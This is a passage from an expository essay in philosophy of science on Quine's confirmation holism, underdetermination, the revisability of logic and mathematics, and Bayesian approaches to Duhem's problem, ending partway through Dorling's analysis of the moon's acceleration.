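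Duhem and Quine did both argue against treating scientific laws as true by definition, though. The philosopher Édouard Le Roy had argued that no experiment can contradict the law that freely falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. If a body's acceleration varies as it falls, we will say that something is interfering and that it is not falling freely, so the law defines "free fall". Duhem agreed that physicists would usually say this, but only because they would otherwise have to rebuild a very successful theory, and he thought they might some day choose to do so. For centuries "Light travels in straight lines" had practically defined a straight line for surveyors and carpenters, but physicists still gave it up to explain how light spreads around obstacles. Gillies points out that the same argument works against the claim that a law is analytic, which is how Quine used it.

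### Grünbaum's dilemma

In 1951 Quine wrote that we can hold any statement true "come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum argued in *The falsifiability of theories* (1962) that this claim is either false or trivial.

Verhaegh sets out Grünbaum's argument as follows. Suppose a hypothesis H and some auxiliary hypotheses A together imply a statement O, and O turns out to be false. To keep H, we need new auxiliary hypotheses that, together with H, imply that O is false. They must not be trivial, because otherwise we could just add "O is false" to the list. But logic does not guarantee that such hypotheses exist, and if none do, we have to give up H.

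We can avoid this result by changing what words mean. Let H be "Ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans", and suppose that people drink buttermilk and stay healthy. We can still hold H true by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. We can keep any sentence this way, but this is trivial because the sentence no longer makes the same claim.

Grünbaum also described a case from geometry in which he thought only one revision was possible. Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses*, argues that this example fails. Even if it does, Quine still needs a reason to think that suitable auxiliary hypotheses always exist.

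Quine replied in a 1962 letter that he found Grünbaum's argument persuasive and that the thesis "as I have used it is probably trivial". He had used it only to argue against ideas such as the view that each sentence has its own share of empirical content. He added that he didn't mind if someone kept a law by changing the meaning of a word, because he was questioning the division between meaning and fact.

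Severo shows that Quine also had another answer, which does not depend on changing meanings. Grünbaum demands that the revised theory predict what actually happened. Quine later said he claimed only that we can stop the theory from making the false prediction: "Inactivating the false implication is all that is at stake." We can always do this by withdrawing an auxiliary hypothesis. For example, someone who believes that buttermilk is toxic can withdraw the assumption that the people who drank it had no antidote. This person no longer predicts that the drinkers will fall ill, but has not explained why they are healthy and may never be able to.

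Conceding Grünbaum's point did not harm Quine's case against the verification theory. That case depends on the prediction thesis, which Grünbaum's argument leaves intact because it begins with H and A implying O together. Even a trivial truth can have important consequences if other people have overlooked it.

But Quine also argued that there is no boundary between analytic and synthetic statements, because we can hold any statement true and can revise any statement. The concession does more damage to this argument. A defender of the boundary can say that anyone who gives up "No bachelor is married" has changed the meaning of a word, as in the buttermilk case. Quine can answer that nobody has explained the difference between a change of meaning and a change of belief. But he had already argued this in the first four sections of his paper, so the claim about keeping and revising statements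 adds little to his case.

The concession also matters for radical conclusions drawn from holism. Some sociologists of science have argued that if the evidence does not determine which belief to give up, the interests of scientists must do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Larry Laudan replied that a revision may be logically possible and still be unreasonable, and that nobody has shown that it is always reasonable to keep a hypothesis. The encyclopedia answers on Quine's behalf that our principles for judging what is reasonable are themselves beliefs we might revise, so they are not a fixed standard. Even if that is right, it does not follow that scientists' interests make the choice. Quine thought that our general preferences for simple theories and small changes mostly settle which belief we give up, and others have proposed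 using probabilities to judge which belief is at fault.

### Two kinds of underdetermination

Philosophers use "underdetermination" for two problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls holist and contrastive. Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails and we do not know which of our beliefs to blame, as with Uranus and Mercury. Contrastive underdetermination arises when more than one theory fits the same evidence. In his discussion of Foucault, Duhem raised the holist problem when he said that the mistake could be anywhere in Newton's optics, and the contrastive problem when he said that light might be something nobody had thought of.

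The contrastive problem has a simple analogy in mathematics. Suppose we measure a quantity y and find that it is 0 when x is 0, 1 when x is 1, and 4 when x is 2. The formula y = x² fits these results, but so does y = x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2). When x is 3, the first formula gives 9 and the second gives 15, so we can measure again. If we get 9, we can reject the second formula. But y = x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits all four results, and however many measurements we make, infinitely many formulas will fit them. We can tell from each new measurement exactly which formulas are wrong, so the question of what to blame does not arise here.

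Deciding which part of a theory to change after a failed prediction is a different problem from choosing between theories that fit the same evidence. Even if we knew that only one theory fitted the evidence so far, we would still not know which part of it to change when a prediction failed. Several theories could also fit the evidence even if we always knew which part to change.

In the formula example, some further measurement would always distinguish any two formulas. A more serious possibility is that two theories predict the same results for every possible observation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives the example of two theories that share Newton's physics, where one adds that the universe as a whole is at rest and the other adds that it is moving at some constant speed in a straight line. If Newton's laws are true, nobody inside the universe could detect the difference.

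Severo explains why Quine thought that holism makes it plausible, but does not prove, that there are rival theories with all the same predictions. One reason is that, although there are always several ways to revise a theory after a failed prediction, the revised theories may make different predictions elsewhere. We could have accounted for the orbit of Uranus by adding a planet or by changing the law of gravity, but only the first predicts that we will see a new planet through a telescope.

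Theories that agree about all observations may also differ only in wording. *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015) discusses Quine's example of swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. The new version contradicts the old one, since it says of "molecules" what the old one said of "electrons", but it is plainly the same theory. Quine therefore counted two versions as one theory if they have the same observable consequences and we can make them logically equivalent by reinterpreting their terms. By this standard, van Fraassen's pair may not be rivals either, since we can apparently turn one into the other by subtracting the supposed motion of the universe from every velocity.

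According to Adeel, by 1975 Quine had given up the general claim that there must be genuine rival theories, partly because he misread a theorem of logic. He still held, more cautiously, that any theory we can write down that implies all the right observations will probably also imply other things, which he called "stuffing", and that different theories may contain different stuffing. Some reinterpretation might show that they are the same theory, but we might never find it. In Severo's view, this remained a conjecture for Quine, and the rest of his philosophy depends on holism, not on the existence of rival theories.

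## The web of belief and what in it can be revised

Logically, we can answer a failed prediction by changing any of the beliefs that led to it, but in daily life we rarely struggle to choose. Someone who opens the fridge and finds no milk stops believing that there is milk in it but still believes that milk is visible. To explain how such choices work, Quine compared everything we believe, from everyday geography to logic, to a fabric that meets experience only along its edges. He made this comparison in the last section of *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Philosophers now usually speak of the web of belief, after the title of a short 1970 book by Quine and J. S. Ullian. When an experience goes against expectation, we change our minds about some statements, and because logic connects statements, we may then have to change our minds about others. The laws of logic are also statements in the web.

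### Centre and edge

Quine also explained the metaphor in literal terms. A statement is near the edge, or periphery, if particular experiences would probably lead us to revise it rather than others. One of his examples is "There are brick houses on Elm Street". Suppose we walk the length of the street and see only wooden houses. We could keep the statement by deciding that we had hallucinated, but we would almost certainly give it up, along with a few related statements about the street. His other example is "There are no centaurs". If a creature with a man's chest and a horse's body walked out of a wood, and vets found no trick, we would revise that statement and some others about which animals exist.

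By contrast, it is hard to think of an experience that would lead us to give up just "Energy is never created or destroyed" or "Seven plus five is twelve". Quine calls such statements central, meaning only that no particular experience is especially closely connected with them. The difference between centre and edge is therefore one of degree, and it depends on which statements people tend to give up in response to which experiences. These tendencies also help explain why the verification theory is so attractive. The same sights so consistently make us give up the statement about brick houses that they seem to be evidence about that statement alone.

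Because the difference is only one of degree, Quine thought that we could in principle keep any statement at the edge and give up any statement at the centre. His example of a central statement is the law of excluded middle, which says that for any statement p, either p or not p. Quantum mechanics does not in general give a particle both an exact position and an exact momentum, so if we have just measured an electron's momentum, we might hesitate to call "The electron is in the left half of the box" either true or false. In 1944 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a logic with a third value, "indeterminate", for such statements. Quine did not endorse any such proposal, but he asked how changing logic to simplify physics differs in principle from replacing Newton's theory with Einstein's.

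### Conservatism and simplicity

According to Verhaegh, Quine gave several lists of the maxims that guide revision, and all of them include minimum mutilation and simplicity. Minimum mutilation means disturbing the system as little as possible. This is why we give up our belief about the brick houses and not our trust in our eyes, which supports thousands of other beliefs. Logic seems so secure for the same reason, since changing it could affect our reasoning about every subject. Simplicity means preferring the system with the simpler laws.

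The maxims of simplicity and conservatism can conflict. In Duhem's example of two physicists whose theory has failed, the one who adds corrections makes the smaller change, but the one who replaces a basic hypothesis may end up with the simpler theory. Quine pointed out that nobody has a general measure of either simplicity or conservatism, let alone a way to weigh one against the other. Partly for this reason, he saw "no hope of a mechanical procedure for optimum hypothesizing." The same problem arose on a small scale in Carnap's construction of the physical world, when the rule about slow movement favoured one position for the red spot and the rule about straight paths favoured another.

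In 1951 Quine gave simplicity a very large role. He asked readers to imagine that we had only whole numbers and fractions. Our algebra would be awkward because two, for example, would have no square root. If we then filled the gaps by pretending that irrational numbers existed, the rules would become much simpler, and we could get more quickly from one law about fractions to another. Quine thought that physical objects do the same for our beliefs about experience. We cannot define them in terms of experience, but assuming that they exist lets us organize our experiences and predict new ones. He added that Homer's gods differ from physical objects only in degree in this respect. He believed in physical objects and not in the gods because assuming that objects exist has worked better.

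This is where Quine departed furthest from Carnap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap believed from the 1930s on that there is no one correct language for science, a view called the principle of tolerance. Once we have chosen a language, we use evidence and the rules of the language to decide which theory to accept. Choosing the language is a practical matter in which we may consider simplicity and convenience. For Carnap, whether to talk about classes (collections, such as the class of all horses) was a question of language, and whether there are centaurs was a question of fact. Quine replied that we also rely on simplicity and convenience when we choose theories. If so, we need the same kind of reason to decide whether there are classes as to decide whether there are centaurs, although the second decision depends much more on particular experiences.

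### How much of science a prediction involves

Quine wrote in 1951 that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science. Verhaegh argues that this and similar remarks run together claims that we should separate:

- Maximal inclusion: every prediction depends on all of science, so every failed prediction counts against all of it.
- Universal revisability: we could in principle revise any statement, because each one helps to imply at least one prediction.
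- Maximal integration: all fields of inquiry form a single system.

Someone could accept universal revisability without maximal inclusion. For example, a mineralogist's prediction that a heated crystal will smell of hydrogen sulfide does not seem to depend on when a Roman emperor died, but an archaeologist who found coins with a later date might still revise the date of his death. Someone could also reject maximal integration and hold that the natural and social sciences are separate systems with different aims, each of which faces the evidence as a whole.

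Looking back in 1991, Quine regretted his "needlessly strong statement of holism". In later work he instead described clusters of sentences just large enough to imply an observable effect of an observable experimental condition. For the mineralogist, such a cluster would include the guess about the crystal's composition, some chemistry and some beliefs about the thermometer. Most commentators have taken this as a retreat from an extreme holism to a moderate one.

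Verhaegh thinks that Quine changed only his emphasis. In the passages where Quine seems to retreat, he calls the strong claim unhelpful rather than false, and says that it is still true "in a legalistic sort of way". The mineralogist could keep every belief in the cluster and blame the logic that connects them with the prediction, or change the meaning of a word. Since all of science shares this logic and language, all of it is open to revision in this thin sense. Verhaegh also points out that Quine's arguments in 1951 never needed maximal inclusion. They show that we can keep any statement if each prediction depends on some other statement that we could blame instead, and they explain why mathematics is meaningful if it contributes to some predictions.

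Verhaegh is probably right that Quine never came to think the strong claim was false, but Quine's view still seems to have changed in more than emphasis. The strong claim is true only because we can change our logic or our language, and Quine had already conceded to Grünbaum that his claim that any statement can be kept is probably trivial if we allow such changes. In 1975 Quine also said that modest clusters of sentences may have their own empirical meaning, whereas in 1951 he had attributed such meaning only to science as a whole.

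Quine continued to support maximal integration. He accepted that scientists in different fields can usually revise their theories without consulting one another, but he thought they all contribute to a single enterprise that aims to predict and understand.

### Why Quine thought the two dogmas were one

Quine said that the belief that each statement has its own evidence and the belief in analytic truths are "at root identical". He started from the truism that truth in general depends on both language and the world. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also if "killed" had meant "fathered". This tempts people to divide the truth of each statement into a part that comes from language and a part that comes from fact. For an empiricist, the factual part must consist of the experiences that would confirm the statement. Some statements might then have no factual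 part, and these would be the analytic ones.

Both dogmas assume that we can separate what language and experience each contribute to the truth of a single statement. Quine called this assumption "nonsense, and the root of much nonsense". Science as a whole depends on both language and experience, but we cannot work out how much each contributes to any one statement. Similarly, the area of a rectangle depends on its length and width, but it makes no sense to ask how many of its square centimetres are due to the length.

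This explains why someone who believes in separate evidence for each statement will probably believe in analytic statements too, but someone can give up the first belief and keep the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap accepted confirmation holism in 1934 and still distinguished analytic from synthetic statements. He could do both because he based the distinction on the rules of a language, not on the evidence for each sentence. Quine's stronger point against Carnap was that holism makes the distinction unnecessary. Verhaegh writes that Quine thought empiricists had used it mainly to explain how mathematics can be meaningful without evidence of its own. If mathematics is meaningful because it helps the sciences make predictions, as Quine believed, that explanation isn't needed.

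### Giving up a belief and changing a meaning

Paul Grice and Peter Strawson published the best-known defence of the analytic-synthetic distinction in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956). They began with the fact that philosophers largely agree about which statements to call analytic, even when they meet new examples. People who had only memorized a list could not do this, so the word must mark some difference. Quine might answer that philosophers agree only because they share a mistaken theory, but then he would need to show that they do. Grice and Strawson also thought that Quine's doubts would apply to ordinary talk. If we cannot make sense of two expressions having the same meaning, we cannot make sense of a correct translation either.

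Grice and Strawson were not troubled by Quine's failure to define "analytic" without using related terms, because we can explain a word without defining it. Suppose someone tells us that a neighbour's three-year-old child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic. We would not believe it, but if the child then explained the theory and answered questions about it, we would have to admit that the claim was true. Now suppose someone insists that the three-year-old is literally an adult, and that the child is not a freak of nature. We would not know what evidence to look for, and would suspect that the speaker does not know what "adult" means. Grice and Strawson use this contrast between disbelieving a claim and failing to understand it to explain logical impossibility.

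Grice and Strawson accepted Quine's claim that any statement can be revised, but distinguished two ways people can stop accepting a sentence. People may discover that what they used to say is false, or they may begin to use its words in a different sense. If "No bachelor is married" can become false only after "bachelor" has changed its meaning, then the sentence expressed an analytic truth before the change. On this view, nobody can refute an analytic truth, although people can always stop using the words that express it.

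Grice and Strawson also suggested that the verification theory's account of synonymy could survive confirmation holism. If an experience confirms a statement only given certain assumptions, we can say that two statements are synonymous when, on the same assumptions, the same experiences confirm them to the same degree. They did not try to work this out, and it faces a difficulty. If we assume that men often stay bachelors after they marry, seeing Tom get married is strong evidence against "Tom is an unmarried man" but little or no evidence against "Tom is a bachelor", so the two statements would not be synonymous. We would have to rule out the assumption because it conflicts with what "bachelor" means, but then we would be relying on meaning to explain sameness of meaning.

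The distinction between a change of belief and a change of meaning has a similar weakness. Quine could ask how to tell them apart in a difficult case, and Grice and Strawson gave no general test.

### A test for change of meaning

Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, notes that Quine's claims are interesting only if they mean that someone could rationally keep or reject any statement, not just that a stubborn person could. His example is Fred, who says that all bachelors are untidy. Told of a tidy unmarried man of 25, Fred replies that the man is no bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. Told of a 35-year-old with a spotless apartment, he replies that the man is not tidy, because his sock drawer is a mess. Fred can keep answering counterexamples in this way indefinitely.

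To find out whether Fred has changed the meaning of "bachelor", Chalmers asks what he would have said beforehand. The test uses credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Let B be "All bachelors are untidy" and let E describe the tidy man of 25. Fred's conditional credence, written cr(B|E), is how confident he is of B on the supposition that E is true. According to the principle of conditionalization, a rational person who learns E and nothing else of relevance should end up with the credence in B that they previously had on the supposition of E:

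new cr(B) = old cr(B|E)

Suppose Fred's credence in B is 0.95 both before and after he hears about the man. If his old cr(B|E) was also 0.95, he has followed the principle, and he probably never applied "bachelor" to men under 30. If his old cr(B|E) was 0.02, the principle required him to become almost certain that B is false. He did not, so he has either reasoned badly or changed what he means by B. Bad reasoning does not help Quine's case, because nobody doubts that irrational people can hold on to any belief.

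If Quine is right that we can rationally keep any statement without changing its meaning, then cr(S|E), our credence in S given E, can never be low, whatever the statement S and evidence E. That is plainly false, since our credence in "It is raining here" is very low given that the sky is clear and the ground is dry.

Whether we can rationally revise every statement is a harder question, because Quine then needs only that, for each statement, some possible evidence would make it improbable. Chalmers's handout *Constructing the World, Chapter 7* uses an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. "All cats are animals" looks analytic, but suppose we discovered that the furry creatures in our houses are robots controlled from Mars. Many people would agree in advance that we should then say that cats are not animals. If so, giving up the statement would not change its meaning, and it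 was never analytic in the strict sense. Chalmers accepts this, but sees no reason to think that every statement is like the one about cats. One possible exception is a statement of the form "If D, then S", where D completely describes a possible world, including all the evidence anyone could have there. It is not clear what evidence could make us give up such a statement, since D already includes all of it.

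The hardest cases for Chalmers's test come from new theories. A physicist in 1750, knowing of no alternative to Euclid's geometry, would presumably have called it very probable given the measurements that later supported Einstein. Physicists later gave up Euclid's geometry as a description of space. By Chalmers's test, they were either irrational or had changed what they meant, and neither seems right. Chalmers can reply that the test should use the credences of an ideal reasoner, who would have thought of the alternative in 1750. But to apply the test, we would then need to know which statements an ideal reasoner could give up, and this is much of what Quine and his opponents disagree about. Chalmers grants that he has not explained the a priori in wholly independent terms.

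Some defenders of Quine argue that a change of meaning can be part of a rational response to evidence, since we can have better or worse reasons for using a word in a new way, and evidence can be among those reasons. *Quinean Updates* also argues that Chalmers's criticisms rest on a misunderstanding of Quine's two claims.

Quine eventually accepted part of Grice and Strawson's view. He agreed that giving up a sentence we learned along with its words, the only kind he was willing to call analytic, involves a change of meaning. In 1991 he applied this to modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". He said that anyone who goes against it is flouting what they learned in learning to use "if". But he thought we could still have good reason to make such a change if the new language allowed a better theory. The remaining dispute was over whether analytic sentences have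 a special kind of justification.

### Revising logic

Logic is the hardest test of Quine's claim that we can revise any statement. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the "Adoption Problem" and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, find the claim shocking, because we need no observations to believe that if it's sunny then it's sunny. They accept that logicians have occasionally had to reconsider a principle because it led to a paradox, but logicians discover paradoxes by thinking. Quine says that experimental results could also give us reason to change our logic. They add that if he means only that such a change might be useful, he gives no reason to accept the change to people who think that practical advantage alone can't justify a belief.

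Quine later seemed to exempt logic from revision. In 1970 he wrote that someone who tries to deny the law against contradictions "only changes the subject". Verhaegh explains this with Quine's example of a linguist translating an unknown language. The linguist has provisionally translated "ka" as "and" and "bu" as "not", and then finds that the speakers accept sentences of the form "q ka bu q". The linguist could report that these people believe contradictions. Quine thought it much more likely that the translation is wrong, and that bad translation is what makes people seem to have no logic.

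This sounds like a concession that nobody can really reject a law of logic, but Quine pointed out that we treat every obvious truth in this way. If a neighbour standing in the rain with us calmly denies that it is raining, we also wonder what the neighbour means by "raining". Translators try to interpret speakers as agreeing with them about obvious things, and basic logic is among the most obvious. "Obviousness resists change but does not preclude it," Quine wrote. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from how translators work that we cannot revise logic, but it does not give an example of someone giving up a basic law of logic and still meaning the same by "and" and "not".

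Treating logical laws as statements in the web also raises a technical problem. Suppose a set of beliefs that includes "It is raining or it is not raining" implies a false prediction. If we remove that sentence, the remaining beliefs still imply the prediction, because a logical truth adds nothing to what other beliefs imply. They also still imply the sentence we removed, since it follows from anything. Quine recognized this in *Pursuit of Truth* and exempted logical truths from this kind of revision. Verhaegh answers that we could still change our rules of inference so that the sentence no longer follows.

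The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that changing our logic is not like changing a theory. In *The Question of Logic*, a 1974 lecture, Kripke (2024) criticizes both Quine and Putnam. Putnam had proposed in 1968 that quantum mechanics gives us reason to change our logic. He wanted to reject the distributive law, which takes us from "p, and either q or r" to "either p and q, or p and r". For example, if it is Tuesday and either raining or snowing, then either it is Tuesday and raining or it is Tuesday and snowing. Roughly, Putnam wanted to say that a particle has a certain momentum and is in one place or another, without saying that either it has that momentum and is here or it has that momentum and is there.

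Kripke objected that we cannot adopt a law of logic as a hypothesis and then see what follows from it, because we need logic to work out what follows. He imagined someone who does not see that "All ravens are black" implies that this raven is black. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, call this character Harry. We might tell Harry that every universal statement implies each of its instances. But this is itself a universal statement, so Harry could apply it to the one about ravens only if he could already make this kind of inference, in which case he would not need our help.

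According to Devitt and Roberts, Kripke took this lesson from a story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but not its conclusion. Whenever Achilles gets it to accept that the conclusion follows, it accepts this as one more premise and still does not draw the conclusion. Quine had used a similar argument in 1936, that it takes logic to apply a general convention about logic.

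On Boghossian and Wright's reading, the argument assumes that following an explicit rule means inferring from it what we may do in a particular case. A chess player who knows the rule for castling, for example, checks whether the king and rook meet its conditions and infers that castling is allowed. Following any general rule therefore takes both modus ponens and the inference that Harry lacks. Because the argument concerns these two rules, as it stands it does not rule out adopting a new rule for "not", say. Boghossian and Wright also find a gap in the argument about Harry. It shows that he must make the inference when he follows the rule, but not that he must have been able to make it before he accepted the rule. They still conclude that Quine is wrong about some basic principles, because revising any theory requires reasoning.

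Kripke's argument weakens Quine's position less than it may seem to. Quine can say that our most basic habits of inference are inborn or picked up without choice, and that experience supports them because the theories we build with them succeed. A person can also give up the law of excluded middle without being in Harry's position. They can keep using modus ponens and the inference about ravens, and merely stop inferring "p or not p". Intuitionist mathematicians reason this way, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson remembers contemporaries at Oxford who seemed to have adopted their logic. Putnam later withdrew his proposal about quantum mechanics, but he had been able to argue for it.

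Modus ponens is different, because anyone who argued from experimental results that we should give it up would probably use it in the argument. This would not make the conclusion false, but it is hard to say how the person would reason afterwards. Quine's claim covers statements, and we can imagine rejecting the statement that modus ponens is a valid rule. Kripke's example suggests that drawing a conclusion is something we do without consulting a statement. If he is right, the web contains our beliefs about logic but not all of the logic we use in reasoning.

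### Revising mathematics

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine thought arithmetic seems independent of experience because it belongs to almost every part of systematic knowledge. He did not think that we learn it by counting pebbles, or that any particular experience confirms that two and two are four. To give up arithmetic, we would have to replace nearly everything we know with a system that nobody has begun to imagine. Nothing in principle rules this out, but because we cannot picture such a change, the truths of arithmetic seem necessary.

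This explanation suits arithmetic better than it suits set theory, where mathematicians still disagree about which axioms to accept. Quine wanted to settle such questions by the standards of simplicity and economy that scientists use. In *Pursuit of Truth* he therefore favoured the axiom V = L, which says, roughly, that every set can be built up in stages by explicit definitions. Most set theorists reject this axiom because they think it leaves out too much.

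Penelope Maddy argued in *Naturalism in Mathematics* (1997) that Quine was applying the wrong standards to mathematics. Natural scientists assume that something exists only if they need it to explain what they observe, whereas set theorists posit as many sets as they can without contradiction. Quine insisted that philosophers should not impose outside standards on physics, and Maddy thought that, by the same reasoning, neither philosophers nor physicists should impose them on mathematics. On her view, mathematics and the sciences do not form a single system in the way Quine supposed.

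Verhaegh reports the usual reply, that astrologers also have their own standards, but nobody thinks we should judge astrology by those standards alone. Maddy answers that mathematics differs from astrology because it is enormously useful to science. Her critics reply that the value of mathematics then depends on its place in science as a whole, and that scientific standards should have some influence on mathematics, at least in a crisis.

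The reply shows that mathematicians owe their special authority partly to the success of science, but it does not show that scientists' standards are the right ones for choosing axioms, since science may benefit most when mathematicians explore without asking which sets anyone will need. The reply is weakest for the parts of mathematics that have no application. If mathematics is supported because it helps us to predict, these parts have no support. According to Verhaegh, Quine changed his mind several times about what to say about them.

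## Whether evidence can be traced to one part of a theory

Quine thought that experiments support mathematics because scientists need it to make predictions. If he was right, evidence for a theory is also evidence for the mathematics in it. More generally, when several beliefs together lead to a prediction, logic does not determine how much credit each deserves if the prediction succeeds, or how much blame if it fails. But people often seem to have good reasons to credit or blame one belief in particular, and several philosophers have tried to say what those reasons are.

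### What a pregnancy test tests

The American philosopher Elliott Sober uses the example of a pregnancy test to argue against confirmation holism. A woman who tests positive can conclude that she is pregnant only by relying on an auxiliary hypothesis, that the test is reliable. Sober says the result is evidence about whether she is pregnant, but not about whether the test is reliable. To learn about the test's reliability, someone would have to try it on people already known to be pregnant or not pregnant.

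Sober compares hypotheses by how probable each makes the evidence. Suppose a reliable pregnancy test gives the right answer 99 times in 100, and an unreliable one gives positive and negative answers at random. With a reliable test, a positive result is 99 times as probable if the woman is pregnant as if she isn't, so the result strongly favours pregnancy. But if she was as likely to be pregnant as not before the test, a positive result had a probability of one half whether the test is reliable or unreliable, so it does not favour either view of the test.

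This separation depends on the figures. If the woman had only one chance in ten of being pregnant, a positive result would be nearly five times as probable with an unreliable test as with a reliable one, so she should also become more suspicious of the test. If a man got a positive result, we would blame the test entirely, because we have independent grounds for thinking that he isn't pregnant. Sober requires that our reasons for an auxiliary hypothesis depend neither on the hypothesis we are testing nor on the result. This would have blocked Berlin's argument against Ayer, since nobody has any independent reason to believe "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red".

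One reply on Quine's behalf is that he was only making the logical point that statements imply predictions jointly. He never denied that we can have good reason to blame one of them when a prediction fails, and the mineralogist in his own example sensibly drops the guess about the crystal. Sober accepts the logical point. According to Morrison's *Evidential Holism*, he calls it an "unexceptional observation", but philosophers have used variations on it to argue for much more controversial conclusions, for example that there is no knowledge independent of experience.

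The reply answers Sober's objection but leaves Quine with a weaker thesis. If holism is only a point about logic, it does not follow that evidence for a theory supports every part of it equally, or at all. Quine's case against the verification theory still holds. The positive result supports "She is pregnant" only for someone who has reason to trust the test, so whether it is evidence for that sentence depends on what else we believe.

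Another question is whether auxiliary hypotheses need to be true. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that Duhem was wrong to treat background theory as a set of premises in an argument for or against a hypothesis. On Dethier's view, scientists use it as a tool, which has to be reliable rather than true. For example, a laboratory might design a good pregnancy test using a chemical theory that is false in some detail. If someone later corrected the theory, nobody would need to reconsider the earlier results. This makes it easier to trust an auxiliary hypothesis, but when a prediction fails, the tool may still have been unreliable on that occasion.

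### Credit and irrelevant additions

Sober also applies his method to mathematics. When physicists use an observation to decide between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's, they use the same arithmetic with both theories. The observation can favour one theory over the other, but it cannot favour arithmetic over an alternative, because no alternative is being tested. Quine could answer that every success of a theory containing arithmetic is also evidence for arithmetic. This answer assumes that evidence for a theory is evidence for each of its parts, and there are clear cases in which it is not.

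General relativity correctly predicts the extra shift in Mercury's orbit. The theory still implies this shift after an unrelated claim, such as "The moon is made of cheese", is added to it. If a hypothesis gains support whenever it implies something that turns out to be true, the shift supports the enlarged theory as well. If support for a theory is also support for each of its parts, the shift is evidence that the moon is made of cheese. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, call this an undesirable consequence of naive deductive accounts of confirmation, and add that accounts based on probability may seem to share it.

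The probabilistic accounts rely on Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. If H is a hypothesis and E is some evidence, the rule is

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior probability, or how confident someone is of H before learning E. P(E|H) is how probable E is if H is true, and P(H|E) is how probable H is given E. The rule follows because the probability that H and E are both true equals both P(E|H) × P(H) and P(H|E) × P(E). Bayesians treat these probabilities as credences and revise them by conditionalization, the principle behind Chalmers's test for changes of meaning.

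Suppose general relativity has a prior probability of 0.5, and the shift in Mercury's orbit is certain if the theory is true and has a probability of 0.25 if it is false. The overall probability of the shift is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and observing it raises the probability of the theory to 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8. Suppose also that the chance that the moon is made of cheese is one in a million, whatever is true of gravity and of Mercury. The probability of the enlarged theory then rises from 5 in ten million to 8 in ten million, but only because general relativity has become more probable, since the chance that the moon is made of cheese is still one in a million.

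Part of the puzzle comes from the word "confirm". *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013) quotes Carnap's remark that it can mean "making firm" or "making firmer". Mercury's orbit makes the enlarged theory slightly firmer, but nowhere near firm. Hawthorne and Fitelson add that the irrelevant addition weakens the support, so the enlarged theory gains less than general relativity alone. That is true if we measure support by subtracting the old probability from the new one, which gives 0.3 for general relativity and 0.0000003 for the enlarged theory. If we instead divide the new probability by the old one, we get 1.6 for both. Bayesians disagree about which measure to use, but the claim about cheese gains nothing on any of them.

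Belonging to a successful theory is therefore not enough for a claim to share in the theory's confirmation. Physicists use arithmetic, but not the claim about cheese, to derive the prediction about Mercury. Quine can therefore say that arithmetic shares in the confirmation, but he has to appeal to its role in the derivation, which confirmation holism alone does not establish.

### The moon's acceleration

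Bayes' rule can also be used to divide the blame for a failed prediction among the parts of a theory. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, returned to a case he had first analysed in 1979. Astronomers had found that the moon seemed to be speeding up slightly in its orbit over the centuries. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and scientists took the result as a great triumph for the theory. Adams, one of the two mathematicians who predicted Neptune, later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation. The same observations now conflicted with Newton's theory, but scientists treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment. Some writers had taken such episodes as evidence that scientists are dogmatic, but Dorling argued that the reaction was rational.

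Astronomers measured time by the earth's rotation, so to derive a prediction about the moon's motion from Newton's theory (T), they needed the auxiliary hypothesis (A) that tidal friction and similar influences on that rotation were negligible. If tidal friction slows the earth, each day lasts a little longer, so the moon travels a little farther in a day and seems to be speeding up.

Dorling estimated that a typical scientist of the mid-nineteenth century would have given T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6. He treated the two as independent, so that finding out about one would not change the probability of the other. Next he needed to know how probable the observed acceleration was in each case:

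- If T and A are both true, the probability is 0, because together they rule the acceleration out.
- If A is false, some poorly understood influence is affecting the earth's rotation, and it might produce an acceleration of the right size. Dorling put the chance of this at 1 in 20, whether T is true or false.
- If A is true and T is false, some rival to Newton's theory must explain the acceleration. Most of the serious rivals could not, because their laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time and so do not produce a steady speeding up. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel could produce one, but it would usually be far too large. Dorling thought it generous to say that 1 in 50 of the rivals, weighted by how probable scientists found them, would give an effect of the right kind. Such a rival would then have a 1 in 20 chance of getting its size right.

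If e is the small probability in the last case (1 in 1,000), then the probability when A is false is 50e. The following table shows how much each combination contributes.

| Combination | Prior probability | Probability of the observed acceleration | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 50e | 18e |
| T false, A true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | e | 0.06e |
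| T false, A false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 50e | 2e |

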